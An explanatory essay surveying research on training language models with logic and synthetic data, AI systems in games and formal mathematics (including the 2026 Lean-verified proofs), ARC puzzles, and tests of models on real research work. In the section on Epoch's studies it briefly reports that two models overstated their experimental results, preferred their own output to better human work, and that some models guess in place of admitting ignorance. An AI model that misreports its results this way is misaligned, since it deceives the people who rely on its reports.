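In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on logic itself. They collected 247 rules of inference. One rule infers "Q or P" from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". A physician uses this rule to conclude that a patient who has either malaria or bacterial pneumonia needs either an antimalarial or an antibiotic. Their program chained such rules into long derivations about meaningless letters. They trained a small model (254 million parameters) to write the next line of a derivation, then trained it on about 100 billion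 tokens of educational web pages.

The model trained first on logic averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, such as changing the form of a word or understanding a short passage. A model trained only on text averaged 77.3%, and one trained first on brackets averaged 80.3%. The logic training also made the model easier to shrink. Deleting 40% of its weights lowered its score by 14%, compared with 25% for the model trained only on text.

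However, perplexity improved by only about 1%, from 11.18 to 11.07, the same as with brackets. Cheng and colleagues ran the full training only once for each kind of data. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model first trained on abstract data had reached 80%, which may have favoured those models. They did not test reasoning or question answering, so although the study shows that logic helped a small model handle language, it does not show that the model became a better reasoner.

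### Attempts to repeat the gains

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages. They ran each version three times, changing only the *random seed*, which sets the model's starting values and other random details of training. With their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and method of splitting text into tokens. Brackets helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of 8 combinations, so the original finding holds up for English. But a gain in a single run is weak evidence that brackets help, because a different seed can produce a loss.

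Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. For models with 3 billion parameters, starting with brackets raised the average score on ten general tests by 1.3 points, from 49.4%. The advantage lasted through 100 billion tokens of text. In one comparison, a model that had started with brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than one that hadn't did after 84 billion. For models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

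These models became better at recalling a list of words from earlier in a text, but not consistently better at grammar, although improved grammar was the original explanation for the gains. Yamaguchi and colleagues think that matching brackets trains a model to look up a particular earlier item. Training on deleting duplicates, which requires only a record of which items have appeared, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Jiang and colleagues had found that the same training helped, perhaps because they used a few million tokens of it, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion.

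The least favourable results come from Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced one of the results with cellular automata and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they changed one setting, the spread of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. This improved the model that hadn't trained on automata by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models disappeared. In that experiment, training on automata had probably been making up for a poor starting point.

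Stern and colleagues also found that, with the same computing time, models trained only on text were never significantly worse at predicting new text than models trained partly on abstract data. This held even when there were only 100 million tokens of text, which had to be repeated several times. Adding abstract data to the full amount of text did help models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens, roughly as much language as a person may learn from, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

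The models also began to lose their ability to predict automata, brackets or code as soon as the training switched to ordinary text. Mixing the abstract data into every batch preserved this ability but did not clearly improve their performance on text.

The studies by Yamaguchi and Stern conflict less than they seem to, since Yamaguchi's relied on test scores and Stern's mainly on perplexity. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared training on brackets with training on an equal amount of extra text, and restarted the training schedule between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart harms models trained only on text, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the brackets. Training on abstract structure probably gives a model a head start in learning to look things up, but ordinary text seems to teach most of the same skill if the model is trained on enough of it.

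### Learning from random programs

Solomonoff's universal learner considers every program that could have produced its data, which no computer can do. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to approximate it. They ran random programs on a simple universal computer, limited how long each could run, and trained networks to predict the output. The parameters stay fixed after training, so a network has to infer the pattern in a new sequence from the sequence itself.

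Larger networks did better, and their training also helped them on other prediction tasks. The best networks matched context tree weighting, the optimal method for predicting sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of recent bits, but for this test they had been trained on sequences of the same kind.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what happens when a network only comes close to the ideal. Suppose it copies the ideal learner exactly, except after one opening sequence with a one-in-a-million probability, when it predicts the next 10,000 bits by tossing a coin. Averaged over all sequences, this adds at most 0.01 bits to its prediction loss, too little to show up in an ordinary test. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the network gets about half of the 10,000 predictions wrong.

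Li and Teng proved that this is the general pattern. The average extra error over all environments stays in proportion to the network's shortfall. In a single environment, the extra error can be as large as the shortfall divided by that environment's starting weight, up to a constant factor. A medical model could therefore do very well on average and still do very badly on a rare disease. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for tasks that are rare but important.

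Other researchers have extended the work on random programs. Lee and colleagues report that *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trained models on the output of random neural networks, and that these models learned later tasks faster. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) adds a generator that produces the programs, and the learner trains on their output.

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to carry out random, meaningless programs one step at a time. The network could then correctly run programs written by people, including ones that multiply binary numbers and solve SAT problems, a standard kind of logic problem. This is impressive evidence that a network can learn general deduction without any facts about the world. But a program supplies every premise needed to run it, so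 the result is evidence only for reasoning from given premises.

### Logic puzzles for models that have read the web

Other researchers start with a finished language model and train it further on logic. In 2024, Terufumi Morishita and colleagues generated deductions in English about invented facts, so that a model could not answer from memory. They included irrelevant premises to make the problems harder. After this training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained up to 30 points on logic tests and up to 10 on mathematics and programming tests.

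*Logic-RL* (2025), by Tian Xie and colleagues, trained a model by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. A program can check the model's answers and reward correct ones.

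The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. After the training, its scores rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The AIME increase is so large partly because the starting score was low. Still, the puzzles contained no competition mathematics, so the model was applying something it had practised on the puzzles to mathematics.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model sets itself programming tasks and then tries to solve them, so it needs no ready-made puzzles. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model also earns rewards for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time, which discourages tasks that are trivial or impossible.

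A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for programming gained 5 points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics, but a Llama model of similar size gained only about 3 points overall. The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. Qwen's developers had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could learn from self-made tasks without that earlier training.

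The training may mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025, when they trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics or logic. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 points, compared with just under 30 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards, so a result on Qwen alone is weak evidence about what a model learned from the puzzles.

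*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared the effects of training on different subjects, using a dataset of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a process will do) and reasoning about tables. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other subjects. They improved much at logic, simulation or reasoning about tables only when trained on that subject.

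According to the study, pretraining covers the first three subjects well, so reinforcement learning can bring out what a model already knows. The other three are rarer in the training text, so the model has to learn more of the skill from the new problems. On this account, *Logic-RL* worked partly because the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. The same puzzles might help much less with a subject that was barely covered in pretraining.

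### Can reasoning be separated from knowledge?

If reasoning is general and facts are specific, engineers might be able to keep a model's reasoning and discard many of its facts. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed what he called a *cognitive core*, a model with most encyclopedic knowledge removed in exchange for ability. It would have a few billion parameters, small enough to run all the time on a personal computer. It would not store the date of William the Conqueror's death, for example, but it would recognise his name and could look up the date.

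Karpathy argued that today's models are so large partly because they use much of their capacity to memorize a vast amount of poor-quality web text. The core he proposed would still have to understand language, know how to use tools and know roughly what there is to look up.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an attempt to remove memorised text from a trained model. The method measures how quickly the model's errors increase when its weights are changed slightly in a given direction. Changing a direction that helps with many different texts increases errors across the whole dataset. Changing a direction that stores one memorised passage greatly increases errors on that passage but hardly affects other text, so the average effect is close to zero. The researchers ranked the directions by average effect and removed those with the smallest.

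They applied this to OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It lost about 97% of its ability to recite memorised passages. On tests of logical reasoning, such as working out whether a combination of true and false statements is true, the edited models kept between 95% and 106% of their original scores. On arithmetic and on factual questions without a text to consult, they kept only about 66% to 86%. They retained common facts, such as the capitals of countries, much better than rarer ones, such as who runs a company.

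Some sample outputs show the same pattern. Given a list of numbers that went up in tens, the original model continued correctly with 048, 058, 068. The edited model wrote 049, 059, 071, following the general pattern but making arithmetic mistakes. Given the start of a standard website notice, the original model finished it fluently, while the edited model garbled it.

This is good evidence that models store some of what they memorise separately from what they use for logic. But the division doesn't match the usual one between reasoning and knowledge, because arithmetic, which people think of as reasoning, declined about as much as factual recall. The model may have memorised many sums, or its general method for arithmetic may depend on directions that other text rarely uses. The edit also left a lot of knowledge intact, including the English the model needed to read the logic problems.

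Facts also affect how models reason. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* tested models on syllogisms as well as Wason's task. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, because the premises would also be true if roses were trees. The argument is still tempting because its conclusion is true. Like people, the models judged arguments more accurately when logic and common knowledge supported the same answer. The study used models from before 2024, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

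In 2025, Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked inside several language models to see how they complete syllogisms. They found mechanisms that work the same way whatever the argument is about, but other parts of the models, which carry knowledge of the world, interfere with these mechanisms. The mechanisms also worked only for some forms of syllogism, so the models had not learned a complete logic.

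More reasoning does not reliably make up for missing knowledge. In 2025 James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng gave factual questions to a dozen models that reason at length before they answer. Longer reasoning did not consistently make the models more accurate, and it often led to more false answers. When false answers became rarer, it was often because the models declined to answer rather than because they recalled more.

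Karpathy's core would avoid this problem by looking facts up, but it would need enough knowledge to search for the right ones. A physician who has forgotten the dose of a malaria drug can find it in a minute, but one who has never heard of malaria may not think to ask whether a feverish patient has been abroad.

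## How do AI systems perform with known rules and with missing facts?

The rules and the position on the board give a chess player every fact that bears on the next move. Mathematicians are in much the same situation once they have agreed on axioms and definitions. AI systems have done extremely well at games and mathematics, and less well at work where somebody has to find the facts first. This difference may not show that intelligence is mostly logic, because games and mathematics also offer exact scoring and endless practice, which could also explain the success.

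### Games with and without the rules

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's way of learning from the rules alone to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random settings and improves by repeating four steps:

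1. The program explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has seldom tried. It uses the rules to work out where each move leads.
2. After 800 of these explorations, it plays a move, usually one that it explored often.
3. At the end of the game, it uses the rules to determine who won.
4. It adjusts the network so that the probabilities move closer to the search's choices and the estimates move closer to the actual result.

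AlphaZero's search finds better moves than its neural network first suggests. The network then learns to suggest those moves without searching, which makes the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. During play, it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, because the network directed the search to the few most promising moves.

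AlphaZero needed the rules to simulate moves and to score finished games. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2019, could not use the rules to simulate moves, so it learned a world model with three parts. One part turns recent observations into a compact internal state, another predicts the next state and reward after an action, and the last estimates the best action and the eventual score. The model only has to predict what matters for choosing an action, not what the screen will look like.

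MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. The environment still supplied the list of legal moves at each real turn and the result at the end. MuZero also needed a huge amount of experience. The largest version saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about ten years of continuous play. Even so, it scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. MuZero could make up for missing rules only when it had plenty of feedback.

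### Proof as a game

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It works in *Lean*, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a small program can check every step. Mathematicians have used Lean to build *Mathlib*, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

In AlphaProof's version of the game, a position is a list of statements that still need proof. A move is a command such as "use induction on *n*", and the player wins when the list is empty. A neural network suggests commands and estimates how much work is left, and a search explores the most promising commands. Unlike AlphaZero, which needs only one good move at each turn in chess, AlphaProof has to prove both cases when a command splits a statement into two.

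A chess program can practise by starting a new game, but a theorem prover needs a supply of problems. The DeepMind team used a language model to translate about a million problems from mathematical English into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them by trying to prove or disprove each statement. For a very hard problem, it generated many variations and practised on those.

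At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. One of the three was the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth, and together the two programs scored enough for a silver medal. The students had nine hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

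AI systems soon began solving research problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. By May 2026, the agent had solved nine problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the *local smoothing conjecture*, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 and which concerns how waves focus. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), explains that waves can concentrate intensely, but according to the conjecture only briefly, so at a typical moment they are far less concentrated. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional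 case in 2019.

OpenAI's models proved it for every dimension, using an auxiliary equation they constructed for the purpose. They found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn round. The same announcement included a disproof of the *exponential time hypothesis*, which roughly holds that the hardest problems for SAT solvers take exponentially long. Yang notes that turning the disproof into faster practical methods will take much more work.

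OpenAI's models also proved that the lowest possible exponent for multiplying tables of numbers is 9/4, or 2.25. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, which Hutter's program could lower to 2.81. By 2024 people had reduced it to about 2.371, and many researchers expected it to fall eventually to 2. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

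The proof has two halves. In October, OpenAI released a proof that methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out such a method, and other mathematicians proved the result in their own ways. In November came the proof that nothing can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument:

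1. Suppose some method had an exponent below 9/4.
2. One could use it to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different.
3. One could then shrink the result again, and so on.
4. But a separate theorem sets a limit on how small these networks can be. Enough rounds of shrinking would break that limit, so no such method exists.

The most famous new result is the *Riemann hypothesis*, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

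*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, describes how mathematicians verified the proof within a day or so. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

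These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The model completely solved about 6% of the problems it was given. That is extraordinary for problems that had defeated mathematicians, but it also shows that a problem can be hard even when all the premises are known.

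### How much human mathematics went into the proofs?

By one measure, the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis assumes very little. Its main theorems depend only on Lean's built-in rules and three standard axioms, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Roughly, the axioms are that two statements count as the same if each implies the other, that one can pick a member from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat things as equal if a chosen relation links them. None is about prime numbers or the physical world. The proof is the best example so far of how much can follow from a few general premises.

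*Finding* the proof took far more. Riemann posed the question, and Mathlib's contributors supplied definitions and thousands of earlier theorems. Claude had trained on a large amount of human writing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

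In an earlier attempt, in August, Anthropic had a research version of Claude try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function are where they would all be if the hypothesis were true, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic says that this work also drew on decades of research by mathematicians.

Some mathematicians think the AI companies give too little credit for such help. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* criticizes OpenAI for not citing a ten-year-old paper with a passage that closely resembles one in an OpenAI proof, and argues that the paper must have been in the training data. A second dispute concerns a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, which an OpenAI system solved in September using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic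 math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on closely related research, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned from their work which direction to take.

However, the models cannot just have been repeating what people believed. Many experts expected the exponent for multiplying tables of numbers to be 2, and hundreds of papers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so a system that only imitated its training text would have tended towards the wrong answers. Systems that don't specialise in mathematics can also produce such results. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model had no special training in mathematics and no purpose-built method for searching through proofs.

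### Starting from the axioms

A better test of logic with given premises is a system that learns mathematics without human proofs. Lenat tried something like this in 1976, before he began Cyc. His program AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 240 rules of thumb for inventing and judging new concepts. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

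AM could not prove anything, and it eventually stopped finding interesting ideas. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that AM had worked largely because its programming language, Lisp, suited mathematics well. Small random changes to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful mathematical concept, so using Lisp had given AM a helpful inductive bias that its designer had not fully noticed.

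DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) did much better within one field. Its designers supplied rules for deducing facts about lines, angles and circles. A program drew random diagrams, deduced everything it could about each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs. Some proofs used points that the theorem did not mention, and a language model learned from these when to add a helpful point to a diagram. Without training on human proofs, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, close to the average for a human gold medallist.

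*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by Gabriel Poesia, David Broman and colleagues, describes Minimo, an agent that started with only a random network and a few axioms for arithmetic, group theory or the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It invented its own conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned to favour hard ones that it could still prove. Failed attempts usually proved something else along the way, and Minimo could treat that result as if it had been the goal. The agent steadily improved and began to prove some elementary textbook theorems, but it came nowhere near research mathematics.

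Minimo was also a small academic project with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's computing power, so its results do not set a limit on what axioms alone can achieve. AlphaGeometry shows that AI does not need human proofs in at least one field, though its designers chose the deduction rules and the kinds of diagram.

### Puzzles that need little knowledge

In 2019 Chollet designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, to test how well a system learns something new when subject knowledge doesn't help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid of each pair might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require little more than the core knowledge of objects, number and geometry that Spelke attributes to infants.

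Early language models solved few of the ARC puzzles, and GPT-3 solved none. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, and within a year a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored more than 80% on it. But these models were trained on much of the web, and o3 was also trained on ARC's practice puzzles.

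Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went to the opposite extreme with CompressARC (2025), a network that learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It has just 76,000 parameters, which start at random values. It spends about twenty minutes on each puzzle, searching for a short description of the grids. The description's length is the number of bits in a hidden code plus the bits needed to correct mistakes in the grids the network generates from that code. A rule like "fill every enclosed area" shortens the description because the code no longer has to specify each yellow square. The network's answer is the missing grid, which it generates along with the others.

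CompressARC started with no data and solved 20% of the puzzles in ARC's public evaluation set. This is good evidence for the principle behind Solomonoff's learner, that short descriptions tend to capture the rule that generated the data. But Liao and Gu had built several well-chosen assumptions about grids into the network. It treats all colours alike until the puzzle distinguishes them, handles rotated and reflected grids in the same way, and has special operations for extending patterns in straight lines.

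ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops the worked examples. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. Models that did well when shown examples of a rule did very badly when they had to collect the evidence themselves. Models have become much stronger since then, so the launch scores are a poor guide to what they can do now.

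### When the fact is missing

A reasoner that lacks a fact and cannot look it up can either guess or admit that it does not know. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this choice with a test of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Setting | Date | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
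| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | October 2026 | 4% |

Out of 100 questions that it could not answer, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 59 wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Argon about 4. General ability does not explain the difference, since GPT-6.2 Astra had just placed second in the firm's overall ranking and Gemini 4 Carbon had placed first a few weeks earlier. Recognising that a fact is missing is a skill that applies to every subject, and developers have evidently taught it to some models much better than to others.

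Most real work also requires finding facts and deciding which of them matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks are almost equal. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

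The models did better at analysing a data centre, where two versions of Claude reached the level of a contractor. That task involves many specific facts about buildings and equipment, so missing facts can't fully explain the weaker results on the other tasks.

An earlier Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested discovery more directly. Researchers asked two models to invent an improvement to training methods as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

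### Is logic the reason for the difference?

The proofs and Epoch's tasks differ in more than whether all the premises are available. Lean can check a proof exactly and quickly, using few resources, whereas a person had to grade each of Epoch's reports. A conjecture also defines success precisely. We can partly separate these influences by comparing tasks that share one but not another.

| | Quick, exact feedback | Slow or uncertain feedback |
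|---|---|---|
| **Rules known** | Chess, proofs in Lean | A readable explanation of a proof |
| **Facts to be found** | Atari games, weather forecasts | New drugs, Epoch's research tasks |

The Riemann hypothesis provides an example for the upper right cell of the table. Explaining a proof requires no new facts about the world, and the complete argument was already available in Lean. But Alpöge's attempt at a readable version grew to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. No program can check whether an explanation helps a mathematician understand. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew three papers in October after somebody found a sign error, and it had not put any of them into Lean.

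In the lower left cell, AI systems have succeeded without knowing the laws of their subject. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned to forecast the weather from 39 years of records, without being given the physics equations that ordinary forecasting programs use. It beat the leading conventional program on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. It had decades of data to learn from, and every forecast can be checked against the actual weather a few days later.

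Drug research belongs in the lower right cell, but part of it can move left. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues tested which of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing in the laboratory. They trained a network on the results and used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds. Of the 99 most promising, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One of them, halicin, cured infections in mice and did not resemble existing antibiotics. The network could find it because a test in a dish is quick and fairly reliable. Finding out whether a drug is safe and effective in people still takes years.

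Language models have begun to help with such work too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupting particular genes with the scientific literature and proposed biological mechanisms that might explain those effects. This speeds up the search for hypotheses, but scientists still have to test them.

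These cases suggest that quick, exact feedback matters at least as much as having all the premises. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 discussion between Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, they thought AI could help with many lesser-known mathematical problems, especially where answers can be checked reliably. They thought frontier research still depended on human judgement and careful choice of goals. The proofs of that autumn have made some of this out of date, but people still chose the problem in many of them.

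Feedback is not enough on its own either. The models in Epoch's October study could measure exactly how well each new training method worked, but they still fell far short of the human method. Each experiment cost money and took time, so they could not try millions of ideas as AlphaZero could.

AlphaZero and Minimo both had complete rules, exact checking and no human examples. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player within hours, while Minimo reached elementary exercises. Computing power explains part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, and every game ends in a win, loss or draw, which directly measures the player's success. In mathematics, a few axioms yield infinitely many theorems, nearly all of them pointless, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.
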